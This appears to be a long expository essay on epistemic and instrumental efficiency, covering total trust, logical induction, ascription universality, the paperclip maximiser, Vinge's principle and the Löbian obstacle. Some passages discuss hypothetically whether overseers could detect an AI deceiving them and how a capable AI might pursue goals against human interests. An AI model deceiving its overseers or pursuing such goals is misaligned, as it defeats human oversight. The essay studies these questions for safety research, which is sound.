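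for every quantity $X$ and every threshold $t$. In words, on learning that her estimate is at least $t$, you expect at least $t$ too. (Replacing $X$ with $-X$ gives the same rule for estimates of at most $t$.)

Ann's doubts are compatible with this condition. If you learn that the expert gives at least 70% to "Ann is the expert", you can work out that the expert is Ann. You then give that claim 100%, which satisfies the condition because it is more than 70%.

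If total trust fails, there is a decision you would rather make yourself than leave to the expert. For example, suppose you expect a gamble to be worth only 90 when the expert values it at 100 or more, and her other possible valuations are all below 95. If she chooses between the gamble and a fixed payment of 95, she takes the gamble exactly when you expect it to be worth 90, so you would do better to take the payment yourself. The theorem also covers the converse, that if total trust holds for every quantity, you can never expect to gain by keeping a decision for yourself.

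It matters that the condition covers every quantity, not just the probabilities of claims. Dorst had earlier conjectured that the corresponding rule for probabilities, including conditional ones, would be enough, but the team used computational methods to find a counterexample. It has three possible states of the world and a bet that pays 29 in the first, loses 3 in the second and loses 13 in the third. You satisfy the rule for probabilities and give these states probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27. You therefore expect the bet to lose 0.26, even though every opinion that the expert might hold favours taking it.

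Total trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as yours under every proper scoring rule. Molinari (2023) gives a more direct proof for a person's opinions as a whole in *A global accuracy characterisation of trust*. He measures inaccuracy by adding up the mistakes a person would make about gambles, either by accepting those that lose money or by refusing those that make it.

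Squared error alone would not be enough. Suppose you are 80% sure that a butler committed a crime, and you give 10% each to a cook and a gardener. A detective will identify the culprit with certainty if it was the cook or the gardener. If it was the butler, she will be only 60% sure of him and will give the others 20% each. You should expect her to have the lower squared error on every quantity. But she will always give at least 40% to "cook or gardener", which you give 20%. If she decides for you whether to buy a 30-cent ticket that pays $1 if the culprit is the cook or the gardener, she will always buy it, and you expect to lose 10 cents.

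Dorst and colleagues also work out which experts deserve total trust. Your opinions must be a weighted average of those the expert might have, and each possible expert's opinions must be a weighted average of what she would think if told that she was the expert and what the other possible experts think. Ann's probability that she is the expert is 70%, halfway between the 100% she would give if told so and Ben's 40%. Ben passes the same test. If your probability that Ann is the expert is 50%, you can let the expert decide for you. If it is 80%, you shouldn't, because you would want to pay 75 cents for a ticket worth $1 if Ann is the expert, and neither she nor Ben would buy it for you. In the absurd case, Ann's 20% can't be a weighted average of 100% and Ben's 80%, so nobody who thinks either could be the expert should defer.

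These results assume a finite number of possible states. They also describe *global* deference, which covers all questions, whereas most people trust a forecaster about rain but not about their own plans. If the expert is certain of being the expert, global total trust is equivalent to reflection. This equivalence fails when you restrict both conditions to a single question.

The LessWrong post *local trust*, based on *Deference Done Better*, gives the example of a forecaster, Alice, who always puts the chance of rain at 0%, 25%, 75% or 100%. Before hearing her forecast, you think rain is 40% likely. If you learn that she says at least 75%, you move to 75%, but if you learn that she says exactly 75%, you move only to 70%. (These figures are consistent if she says 75% five times as often as 100% and is always right when she says 100%.) You would rather let Alice choose your bets on rain than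 base them on your original 40%. But you expect her forecasts of 75% to be 5 points too high, so you would do even better to hear her forecast and correct it.

### Prices that no quick trader can exploit

The standard probability theory behind these accounts requires every agent to be certain of all logical truths, including the trillionth digit of π, which follows from the definition of π. Real agents are often unsure of facts that follow from what they know, because working them out takes time. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defines good reasoning about such facts by borrowing the idea of a market without exploitable prices.

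Each day $n$, an algorithm gives mathematical sentences prices between 0 and 1. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so the price acts as a probability. A separate process proves more and more theorems over time. A *trader* is a rule for buying and selling shares each day at the algorithm's prices. It must run in *polynomial time*, which means its computing time on day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^3$.

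A trader *exploits* the prices if the possible values of its holdings, given what the proof process has established so far, never drop below some fixed floor but have no ceiling. The *logical induction criterion* is that no polynomial-time trader exploits the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that some computable algorithm meets it. Their algorithm combines the trades of more and more traders, each with a limited budget, and each day finds prices at which the combination can make almost no profit.

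Consider an endless list of sentences, each stating that a particular, very distant digit of π is a 7. Suppose about a tenth of them are true and no quick method can tell which. If the price stayed at 15 cents, a trader could keep selling shares, collecting 15 cents and paying out an average of 10 cents on each. By waiting for earlier bets to be decided before making new ones, it could cap its possible losses while its winnings grew without bound. Prices that meet the criterion must therefore approach 10 cents.

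Garrabrant and colleagues prove a general version of this result for sentences whose truth the proof process eventually settles. No polynomial-time rule can pick an infinite sequence of these sentences on which prices stay too high, or too low, on average. This holds even if the rule uses the prices, for example by picking only sentences priced above 50 cents. The average error can move away from zero, but it must keep returning close to zero.

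The *self-trust theorem* concerns how such an algorithm's prices treat its own later prices. Let $\varphi_n$ be the sentence in question on day $n$, $f(n)$ a later day, and $p$ a threshold. Then

$$E_n\big[\mathbf{1}(\varphi_n)\cdot \mathbf{1}(P_{f(n)}(\varphi_n) > p)\big] \;\gtrsim\; p \cdot E_n\big[\mathbf{1}(P_{f(n)}(\varphi_n) > p)\big].$$

$E_n$ is the algorithm's estimate on day $n$, each $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the claim in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and $\gtrsim$ means that the left side is at least as large as the right, apart from a possible shortfall that shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. Dividing both sides by the last factor shows that the algorithm's present probability for a sentence, conditional on its later price for that sentence being above $p$, is at least about $p$. This has the same one-sided form as total trust, applied to a single claim, with the later algorithm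 as the expert.

The exact theorem replaces the sharp cut-off at $p$ with a slope that rises from 0 to 1 over a narrow range of prices. This avoids paradoxes about sentences that refer to prices. For example, a sentence asserting that its own price today is below 50 cents would be true at 49 cents and false at 50, so no price could match its truth value.

The criterion and the theorem hold only in the limit, because exploitation requires unlimited profit and a trader can make only a finite profit in a finite number of days. You could replace the first million days of prices with nonsense and the algorithm would still meet the criterion, so the criterion doesn't constrain any particular price on a particular day. The known algorithm is also far too slow to use. The criterion doesn't rank agents either, since it compares one set of prices with all polynomial-time traders together. An observer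 with more computing time might still foresee errors in the prices.

### Epistemic dominance

In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Paul Christiano wanted to compare two particular agents directly, and asks whether a system that answers people's questions could be better informed than any simpler computation. The system might be a large team of people, or a debate between two AI programs with a human judge. If a computation could use reasoning that the system could never follow, people might not notice if it deceived them.

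Christiano rejects defining a better-informed agent as one that is more accurate about every quantity, because that standard is unachievable. Even learning a truth makes some estimates worse. If a die lands on 6 and you learn only that the number is even, your probability for a 2 rises from one in six to one in three, though the die did not land on 2.

His definition instead takes the viewpoint of an observer whose expectations are $\mathbb{E}$. An agent with expectations $\mathbb{E}^1$ *dominates* one with expectations $\mathbb{E}^2$ if

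$$\mathbb{E}\big[X \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1, \mathbb{E}^2)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}^1[X] \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1, \mathbb{E}^2)\big]$$

for every bounded quantity $X$ and every "nice" property $\Phi$ of the two agents' expectations. In other words, whatever you learn about the two agents' opinions, your estimate of $X$ equals the estimate you expect the dominant agent to have. If you learn that $\mathbb{E}^1[X]$ is about 20 and $\mathbb{E}^2[X]$ is about 25, you should settle on about 20. Roughly, a nice property is simple to define and doesn't depend on any estimate being exactly right to the last decimal place. Christiano adds this restriction to avoid paradoxes when $X$ is itself about what the agents will do.

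Dominance depends on how an agent reaches its opinions as well as on what they are. Two programs could give identical answers, one by calculation and the other because a programmer typed in a lucky guess. An observer who knew how each worked, but hadn't checked the answers, might trust only the program that did the calculation.

To apply the definition, Christiano has to specify what a computation believes. For the question-answering system, he asks it. For an arbitrary computation $C$, he allows every "reasonable" way of ascribing beliefs. You could assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer from its moves that it expects Black to win a certain line. Or if a program outputs 1 for some number and would have output 0 had the number been composite, you might credit the program with knowing that the number is prime. Christiano admits that he can't make this last method precise, because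 a prime number couldn't have been composite. He also has no exact test for "reasonable", only the idea that the method of ascription shouldn't do the difficult reasoning itself.

A system *epistemically dominates* a computation $C$ if the beliefs it states dominate every set of beliefs that someone could reasonably ascribe to $C$. No fixed system could do this for all computations, since some computation will always be more sophisticated than it. Christiano therefore considers a family of systems $A[C]$, where a more complex $C$ gets a more powerful system, ideally only slightly more powerful than $C$. The family is *ascription universal* if $A[C]$ epistemically dominates $C$ for every computation $C$.

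Christiano does not prove that any system is universal, but he explains how one might dominate a program that someone has selected because it predicts well. Suppose the program reasons from rules such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". A system with access to the same data can follow the program's deductions, see that the rules explain the data well, and infer that they are probably true. It can then draw the same conclusions as the program. This is harder if the program predicts well through calculations with no obvious meaning, because the system would have to search for an interpretation that links the program's internal numbers to facts about the world. Christiano thinks a sufficiently sophisticated reasoner could probably do this, but he calls his argument speculative.

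In the comments below the post, one reader asks what happens if $X$ is a random number that only the observer knows. The equation then fails, however capable the agent is. Christiano accepts that, under his definition, a universal system must know every fact the observer knows. The reader suggests a weaker condition, that once you know the agent's estimate of $X$, nothing else about the two agents' opinions should change your own. A reply shows that this doesn't solve the problem. Suppose $X$ is one of two quantities and only you know which. If the agent estimates them at 10 and 30 and thinks either is equally likely to be $X$, it estimates $X$ at 20. You know that $X$ is the larger one, so learning the separate estimates would change your estimate to 30.

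Another reader objects to ascribing beliefs at all. Inferring an agent's beliefs from its behaviour requires an assumption about how rational it is, so the reader thinks the interpreter is *prescribing* beliefs rather than discovering them. Christiano answers that there need not be a fact about what a computation believes, because the system has to dominate every reasonable ascription. You could ascribe beliefs about what pleases God to a program that adds numbers, but they would be easy to dominate because nothing the program does makes them accurate. This is a good reply to the claim that no ascription is uniquely correct, but it still relies on a distinction between reasonable and unreasonable ascriptions that nobody has defined.

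Another problem is that the definition depends on what the observer knows. A person who knows little chemistry may expect a system to cope with anything a computation attempts, while a chemist could predict a disaster. Christiano considers this dependence an artefact of his definition and hopes that a better one would remove it, perhaps by defining *justified* belief directly. He thinks that would be hard, since philosophers have long worked on similar problems without making enough progress.

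The LessWrong question *What is the connection between these two definitions of ascription universality?* contrasts Christiano's definition with an informal one, under which a system is universal if its explicit beliefs contain as much information as any others you could ascribe to it. An automatic streetlight seems to pass the informal test, even though it isn't better informed than other computations. If the lamp is on, the streetlight "believes" that it is dark, and you can't ascribe any more informative belief to it. The informal test measures how much of a system's own knowledge is explicit, rather than comparing its knowledge with another system's as Christiano's equation does.

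### Which accounts imply epistemic efficiency

Reflection and dominance both imply efficiency relative to the observer whose probabilities they use. Reflection is efficiency for every quantity. Dominance gives the same result when $\Phi$ is the fact that the agent's estimate lies very close to some number $a$, since your own estimate must then be close to $a$ too. Dominance is the stronger condition because it also requires that knowing the other agent's opinions doesn't help you. A commenter on Christiano's post noticed the resemblance to Yudkowsky's notion. If a computation tried to exploit a predictable flaw in the system's reasoning, the system would already know about the flaw, much as a superintelligence would already have lowered an estimate that you could tell was too high.

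The logical induction criterion implies a weaker form of efficiency that holds on average, in the long run, and relative to observers limited to polynomial-time computation. An agent could meet the criterion and still make an error today that you can predict.

Total trust is also weaker than efficiency. Any agent that is efficient relative to you has your total trust on the quantity in question, because if you agree with each of its estimates, you expect at least $t$ whenever its estimate is at least $t$. The example of Alice shows that the reverse is false. Total trust requires only that you prefer her forecasts to the opinion you held *before* hearing them, even if you can improve on them afterwards, which efficiency rules out.

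Blackwell's order doesn't imply efficiency, even when the agent's opinions are calibrated. In the earlier parcel example, the agent's errors had a variance of 1 and yours had a variance of 4. If the errors follow bell curves, adding noise with a variance of 3 to the agent's estimate would give it the same error distribution as yours, so the agent is more informative in Blackwell's sense. You could still improve on its estimate of 20 kg by moving to 21, because your actual errors were independent of the agent's. Blackwell's order doesn't account for this improvement because it compares the two sources as if you could use only one.

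For yes-or-no questions, efficiency implies Blackwell's order. If you would adopt the agent's probability whatever else you know, your own information tells you nothing more about the answer once you have heard that probability. Someone who knew only the agent's probability could therefore imitate your information by adding noise, so your information is a garbled copy of the agent's.

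## When do an agent's choices leave no improvement that you can find?

An agent is *instrumentally efficient* relative to you, within a domain, if you cannot think of a strategy that would serve its goals better than the one it chose. A chess program meets this condition if you can never find a better move than the one it plays, even if better moves exist and the program sometimes loses.

Let $x$ be the strategy the agent chose, $y$ an alternative that you can think of and the agent could have chosen, and $I$ everything else you know. Write $U(y)$ for the utility the agent would get from $y$, judged by its own preferences. The agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you if

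$$E[U(x) \mid x \text{ chosen}, I] \;\ge\; E[U(y) \mid x \text{ chosen}, I]$$

for every such $y$. As with estimates, the expected values use your probabilities. In words, once you have seen what the agent chose, you don't expect any alternative you can name to do better. You may well have preferred another strategy until the agent's choice changed your mind.

Arbital's criterion requires at least as much "utility or expected utility" as your best idea would bring, but only expected utility gives a usable condition. If an agent declines to enter a lottery, you can think of every possible ticket number, and one of them will win, so one of the strategies you can think of would have made the agent rich. But you don't know which one, and buying any particular ticket would lower the agent's expected utility.

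An agent can be efficient in its choices but not in its estimates. A chess program that overestimates every move's chance of winning by 5 percentage points still picks the same moves as an unbiased program, because the error doesn't change which move ranks highest. Conversely, an agent might judge three plans perfectly and never think of a fourth that you can see is better. Arbital concludes that an instrumentally efficient agent must be able to think of any useful strategy that people can. This is slightly too strong, since the agent only needs to find a strategy that is at least as good.

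### The paperclip argument

Yudkowsky's standard example is a *paperclip maximiser*, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to bring about as many paperclips as possible. Suppose somebody claims that it will do X, which is to rent an old machine that makes 100 paperclips. You can think of Y, which is to rent a newer machine that you expect to make 120. If the agent is efficient, Arbital allows three conclusions:

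- The agent will not do X.
- If it does X, Y had a flaw that you missed.
- If it does X, X will produce more paperclips than you expected.

Suppose the old machine always makes 100 paperclips. The new one makes 130 if it runs smoothly, which you think is 90% likely, and 30 if it jams, so its expected output is 0.9 × 130 + 0.1 × 30 = 120. If the agent can tell whether the new machine will jam, it rents the old one only when the new one would jam. So when you see it rent the old machine (X), you should lower your estimate for renting the new one (Y) from 120 to 30, and the inequality holds.

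"It will do Y" is not among the conclusions, because there may be a plan Z, which you haven't thought of, that makes 150. All you can infer about the agent's choice is that you should expect it to yield at least 120 paperclips. More generally, you can average both sides of the inequality over everything the agent might choose, weighting each choice by how likely you think it is:

$$E[U(\text{the agent's choice}) \mid I] \;\ge\; E[U(y) \mid I].$$

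You should therefore expect an efficient agent to do at least as well as any single strategy you can name, even if you can't predict what it will do. With the two machines, you expect 0.9 × 130 + 0.1 × 100 = 127 paperclips from the agent, compared with 120 from always choosing Y.

Yudkowsky recommends that people in an argument skip the qualifications and just say that a paperclip maximiser wouldn't do X because Y would produce more paperclips. This is a fair reply to someone who predicts X only because it makes 100 paperclips, since the same reasoning favours Y. It is less reliable as a forecast. With the two machines it would be wrong one time in ten, and more often if the forecaster knew little about machinery.

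A page from the Future of Life Institute applies the same reasoning to AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. According to the page, when professional players thought AlphaGo was making a mistake, they should have concluded that its move was better than they thought or that their own favourite was worse. This reasoning doesn't excuse every blunder, because people can check it against results. The program should do well in the games where it plays surprising moves if those moves are good, and it should no longer count as efficient if it regularly does badly after them.

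### Imagining a time machine

Arbital suggests picturing a very capable AI as a time machine connected to an output channel. For each possible output, the device looks ahead and counts the paperclips that would result, then produces the output with the highest count. This picture is meant to discourage people from imagining the AI as a person with odd desires, as they often do. They might then expect to persuade a paperclip maximiser that it would get more paperclips by trading with humans than by turning them into paperclips. The device has no mind to persuade, but if trade leads to more paperclips, it will trade without anyone having to argue for it.

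The metaphor describes an agent whose choices show no bias that you can detect. An observer of a 1985 chess engine might notice that it moves its queen more often than winning requires. She can find no such habit in a 2015 engine, so she can explain any of its moves only by saying that the move probably helps it win.

The time machine metaphor overstates what an efficient agent can achieve. As Arbital points out, the time machine could instantly find a 4096-bit encryption key, because it would see which key worked. There are about $10^{1233}$ possible keys, and nobody can test more than a vanishing fraction of them. A real agent could fail to find the key and still be efficient relative to you, because you can't find it either. The time machine also always picks the option that will turn out best, whereas a real agent can only pick what looks best on its evidence, which will sometimes turn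 out badly.

### Why market prices offer no counterpart

Stock markets are a precedent for estimates without predictable errors, but not for choices without findable improvements. A share price is an estimate of what a company is worth given what its managers will probably do, so it can be accurate even if they are about to do something foolish. Suppose a company's shares are worth 100 with its present chief executive and 110 without her, and everyone is sure that she will stay. Then 100 is the right price. A trader who knows that she should go can't profit from knowing it without buying the company, so the mistake of keeping her can last for years. Arbital uses this to explain why a company's share price often jumps as soon as it fires its chief executive.

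The closest anyone has come to a market that chooses actions is a *conditional* or *decision market*. For example, a company deciding whether to dismiss its chief executive could compare share prices in two markets, one that cancels all trades unless the company dismisses her and one that cancels them unless it keeps her. Arbital mentions such markets only in passing, saying that most corporations don't use them to choose among known courses of action.

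Conditional prices can lead you to choose the wrong action even when they are accurate. Suppose the company is in hidden trouble half the time, and the directors, who can see this, dismiss the chief executive only when the company is in trouble.

| | Worth if she goes | Worth if she stays |
|---|---|---|
| Company in trouble | 70 | 60 |
| Company healthy | 115 | 110 |

Dismissing her always adds value. But traders know that a dismissal would mean the company was in trouble, so the price conditional on dismissal is 70, and the price conditional on keeping her is 110. The prices reflect what each decision would reveal about the company as well as what it would cause. (The directors could avoid this particular problem by ignoring their private information and letting the prices decide.)

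Conditional markets also need somebody to supply the options. In Arbital's example, nobody knows how to spend a hundred million dollars on a market that would design a nuclear reactor so well that no outsider could name a better design. Traders could price ten designs only after someone had drawn them.

### Behaviour alone doesn't reveal goals

Yudkowsky's three conclusions also assume that the agent wants paperclips. If it does X, it may want something else. To apply the definition, you need to know the agent's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that you can't infer these goals from the agent's behavior without further assumptions.

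They describe an agent by a reward function $R$, which measures how much the agent values each action in each situation, and a *planner* $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and biases. Someone who observes the agent sees only the resulting policy $\pi = p(R)$ and has to work out both $p$ and $R$. But for any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into $\pi$, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces $\pi$.

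A chess player who leaves her queen to be captured may be a weak player who wants to win or a strong one who wants to lose. In general, if a planner and reward $(p, R)$ fit an agent's behaviour, so do the opposite reward, $-R$, and a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it is given. Two other pairs also fit the behaviour but give opposite verdicts on the agent's efficiency. The first gives the agent a reward of 1 for whatever it actually does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward. Under this pair every agent is perfectly efficient, because nobody could improve on any of its choices. The second gives a reward of −1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that always takes the lowest reward, so the same agent makes the worst possible choice every time.

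More observation won't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the agent's whole policy. Choosing the simplest pair of planner and reward function doesn't help either. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Suppose the agent's behaviour takes a million bits to describe. No pair that fits can be much shorter, because running the planner on the reward function reproduces the behaviour. The absurd pairs are barely longer than a million bits, since they consist of the behaviour plus a short instruction. Reversing a sensible pair also adds almost nothing to its length, so choosing the simplest pair doesn't reliably separate a person's real goals from their exact opposite.

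Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true account of a human being is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify every bias in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They admit that the length of a program depends on the computer language, and that someone could design a language in which the true account was the shortest, but such a language would already have to contain the answer.

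All the pairs that fit imply the same behaviour, so the ambiguity doesn't matter if you only want to predict what the agent will do. You can predict a strong chess program by treating it either as a good player that wants to win or as a hopeless player that wants to lose. But you can't say whether it is efficient until you decide which description to use. The usual methods of inferring goals assume that the agent acts optimally, or does so with some random slips. It would be circular to infer an agent's goals this way and then report that its choices served them well.

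People do judge one another's goals and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share beliefs, which they could not have learned from observation alone, about what others are likely to want and what counts as sensible behaviour. They call these beliefs *normative assumptions*. For example, we assume that chess players usually want to win. An observer of a program may also know, apart from its behaviour, what its designers built it to do.

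Observers can sometimes infer that an agent is highly capable from a weak assumption about its goals. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of people finding a giant alien machine full of superconducting cables, which carry electricity without loss. If they assumed that the aliens weren't trying to build something wasteful, they could infer that the aliens were highly capable without knowing what the electricity was for or what the aliens' final goal was.

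### Which options did the agent have?

Even if the agent does want paperclips, it may do X because Y wasn't available. Suppose a delivery robot takes a long route, and you know a shortcut over a bridge. The robot has made a mistake if it could have used the bridge, but not if it was too heavy to cross. The definition compares only strategies that were available to the agent, so an observer who is wrong about the robot's weight will also be wrong about its efficiency.

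It is also hard to define what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The term $U(y)$ in the inequality can't mean the utility you expect on learning that the agent chose $y$, because you have already seen it choose $x$. The probability that it chose $y$ is now zero, and conditioning on that event would mean dividing by zero. In chess, the rules let you play out the other move and see what follows. Elsewhere you need a theory of what the alternative would have led to.

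Demski and Garrabrant (2019) show in *Embedded Agency* how this problem can make an agent choose badly. A program can take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and is designed to get as much money as possible. It searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 brings more, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. But if it searches for long enough, it always takes the $5.

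The reason is *Löb's theorem*, by which you can prove $P$ if you can prove "if there is a proof of $P$, then $P$ is true". Let $P$ be the statement "if the program takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". Suppose there is a proof of $P$. The program will find it and take the $5. The first half of $P$ is then true. The second half is true as well, because the program doesn't take the $10, and in ordinary logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So a proof of $P$ would make $P$ true. The program can prove this too, so by Löb's theorem it can prove $P$. It finds the proof and takes the $5, although anyone watching can see that taking the $10 would be better.

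### Vinge's principle

You may also be unable to predict choices that you can't improve on. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, in a domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. The principle is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, telling Vinge that neither he nor anyone else could write that story.

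Deep Blue was the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you knew exactly where Deep Blue would move in any position, you could play as well as it did by making those moves yourself. You can't play that well, so you can't predict its moves. For the same reason, anyone who writes a program that plays better than she does can't predict its moves unaided.

The argument rules out perfect prediction, but not good guesses. A club player can foresee that Deep Blue will recapture a piece, and she might predict most of its moves and still lose because of the others. The argument also applies only to skill at *choosing*. Predicting that a sprinter will run straight down his lane won't help you keep up with him. It fails, too, in domains simple enough for the observer to find the best action, such as tic-tac-toe.

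In a comment below the Arbital entry, a reader objects that a person could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its program with pencil and paper. On this view, the computer is only faster than us, not better at chess. A program that examined a million positions a second and took three minutes over each move would examine 180 million positions per move. A person who worked through one position a minute without stopping would need about 340 years to predict a single move.

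The commenter is right that the principle needs a time limit, but the objection doesn't show that someone could predict a program's moves without being able to play as well as it does. A person with the program's instructions could do both if she had 340 years per move, and neither if she had three minutes. Arbital also excludes machine help, since anyone with a copy of Deep Blue could predict its moves.

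In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy applies the principle to superintelligence. He argues that a person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as it is, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. He accepts that people could still predict some of its behaviour better than chance. He also concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible, but this doesn't follow. Nobody can predict every floor at which a lift will stop, but its designers can still make sure that the doors never open between floors. Guaranteeing safety requires showing that none of the agent's possible actions is dangerous. This may be very hard to show for a superintelligence, but it doesn't require knowing which action the agent will take.

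### Why outcomes stay predictable when moves do not

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their styles apart, so in any position his best guess at the next move would be the same for either player. Yet he believes that Kasparov is better, and therefore predicts that Kasparov will probably win.

The same thing happens when a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can predict that you will arrive, even if you can't predict a single turn and don't know where the journey starts. But you need to know that your friend wants to get you there and knows the city well enough to do it. Such predictions depend on knowing the agent's goals and on what stands in its way. If Kasparov played someone equally strong, you would be no better at predicting the result than the moves.

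Some readers of the essay doubted that this has much to do with intelligence. One pointed out that if a thermostat is set to 20°C, you can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on. The comparison is good because the thermostat and the driver both adjust their actions to reach a fixed result, so the result varies less than the actions. You can therefore predict the outcome of unpredictable actions even when the agent is very simple.

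Another reader mentioned a pinball, which will end up in the hole at the bottom of the table whatever path it takes. The resemblance is weaker here because you can calculate where the ball will end up if you know the chance that it will go left or right at each bumper, whereas knowing how likely Kasparov is to make each move wouldn't be enough to tell you who will win.

Arbital makes this last point with a thought experiment. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down how likely you think each legal move is. An imaginary program called RandomBlue then picks its own moves at random according to your probabilities. You have the same expectations about both programs' next moves, but you expect Deep Blue to beat you and RandomBlue to play badly.

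The difference appears when you see a surprising move. Suppose you think a quiet move would give the program a 60% chance of winning and a sacrifice 20%, so you think there is a 2% chance it will play the sacrifice. If RandomBlue plays it, you still estimate its chance of winning at 20%, because a random choice gives you no evidence about the position. If Deep Blue plays it, you infer that Deep Blue rated the sacrifice above the quiet move. You should then either raise your estimate for the sacrifice or lower your estimate for the quiet move, as in the paperclip argument. A very unlikely move has to beat every alternative, so you should mostly conclude that the sacrifice is better than you expected.

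You can learn something about the position from Deep Blue's move only because you haven't worked out the consequences of each move yourself. An observer with unlimited computing power would already know what the sacrifice was worth and would learn nothing from seeing it. Arbital calls the ordinary observer's state of mind *Vingean uncertainty*. As you become more convinced of an agent's ability, you become less sure of its next action and more sure of the result.

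### Unpredictable agents that are not more capable

Vinge's principle is that more capable agents are unpredictable in rich domains, but the converse doesn't hold. If a program picks uniformly among 20 legal chess moves, you will predict its move wrongly 95% of the time, yet a beginner will beat it.

An agent can also be unpredictable without being random. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent *cognitively uncontainable* to an observer in a given domain if the observer can't hold all its possible strategies in mind. Often the agent is uncontainable because it is more capable, but it could also be less competent than people overall and search among strategies they rarely consider. Arbital suggests that most stories about algorithms doing surprising things fit this second case. So a program doing something its designers never imagined is not, by itself, evidence that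 they couldn't have done better.

Whether you can contain an agent depends on the domain, just as capability does. A novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but she can be confident that it won't knock the board over.

In a stronger form of uncontainability, you wouldn't recognise a winning strategy even if somebody showed it to you in advance. Someone in the 11th century who wanted to cool a house could understand a plan to run river water over its surfaces, but a sketch of an air conditioner would mean nothing to him because he wouldn't know the physics that makes it work. Similarly, you might see an efficient agent choose X and correctly infer that X is better than it looks, but studying X wouldn't tell you why.

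Arbital warns that it is hard to set a low upper limit on what a strongly uncontainable agent could achieve, but some limits still hold. In an example Yampolskiy quotes, people understand chemistry well enough to be confident that no agent, however intelligent, could turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reactions. People understand human psychology much less well, so they have less reason to be confident about what a capable agent could persuade them to do.

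### Approving an agent whose actions you can't predict

Deep Blue's programmers had to decide whether to run it against Kasparov without knowing what moves it would make. They knew from how it searched for moves that it would try to win and would do so effectively. Arbital uses the term *Vingean reflection* for reasoning about an agent, especially one similar to yourself, whose exact actions you can't predict. A chess player does this whenever she decides to think for another minute. She can't know what she will think, or she would have thought it already, but she expects thinking longer to help her win.

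The problem is most serious for an agent that designs a more capable successor. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares (2015) ask how an agent could reason reliably about far more intelligent future versions of itself. It can't check the successor's actions one by one, so it has to establish a general claim, such as "whatever action the successor takes, it will first have proved that the action is safe".

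A designer would like to know that the averaged inequality from the paperclip argument holds when $U$ is her own utility. She could then expect the successor to do at least as well as any plan of hers, without knowing what it will do. But instrumental efficiency guarantees the inequality only when $U$ is the successor's utility, so a perfectly efficient successor with different goals could be disastrous for her.

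Proving such a general statement runs into Löb's theorem. Suppose an agent acts only after proving that an action is safe, and its successor follows the same rule with the same logic. To approve the successor, the agent has to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, an agent that could prove this about every statement could also prove every statement, including "this dangerous action is safe". So an agent with consistent logic can't place this kind of trust in a successor that reasons as it does, let alone in one with a more powerful logic. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this the *Löbian obstacle*. (An agent *tiles* if it builds successors that share its important properties, like a repeated pattern of tiles.)

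Löb's theorem doesn't apply in the same way to agents that reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some results for such agents when they are *updateless*, meaning that they choose the actions they would have wanted to commit to before making any observations. One version picks its entire policy at once by maximising expected utility. The paper proves that this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that its utility depends only on its outward behaviour. Under that condition, any policy that involves self-modification is exactly as good as a policy that behaves identically without it.

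But an agent that picks its entire policy at once never has to trust a later self whose actions it can't foresee. A second version chooses one action at a time and remains uncertain about its other choices, which is closer to what Vingean reflection requires. For this agent, Demski and colleagues also have to assume that if some complete policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each action in that policy looks at least as good to the agent as the action it would actually take. With this assumption, the agent again has no reason to modify itself. They find the result unsatisfying because the agent's trust in itself rests on the assumption that its decisions are good, not on anything about how it makes them.

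## Can capability be measured by a single number?

Efficiency is a test of whether you can improve on an agent, but it doesn't measure how far ahead of you the agent is or rank two agents that are both efficient relative to you. A numerical score would do both. Yudkowsky proposed one in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), based on how rarely chance would produce a result as good as the agent's. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed another in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Their score adds up the rewards an agent would earn in every environment that a computer could simulate.

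### Optimisation power

To calculate an agent's *optimisation power*, you list the possible outcomes, rank them by the agent's own preferences, and find the share that are at least as good as the outcome $x$ it achieved:

$$OP(x) = -\log_2\left(\frac{\text{number of outcomes at least as good as } x}{\text{number of possible outcomes}}\right).$$

If there are 1,000 possible outcomes and 5 are at least as good as the agent's (counting its own), the share is 0.005 and the agent has exerted 7.6 bits of optimisation power. Each extra bit halves the share, so 20 bits corresponds to a share of about one in a million.

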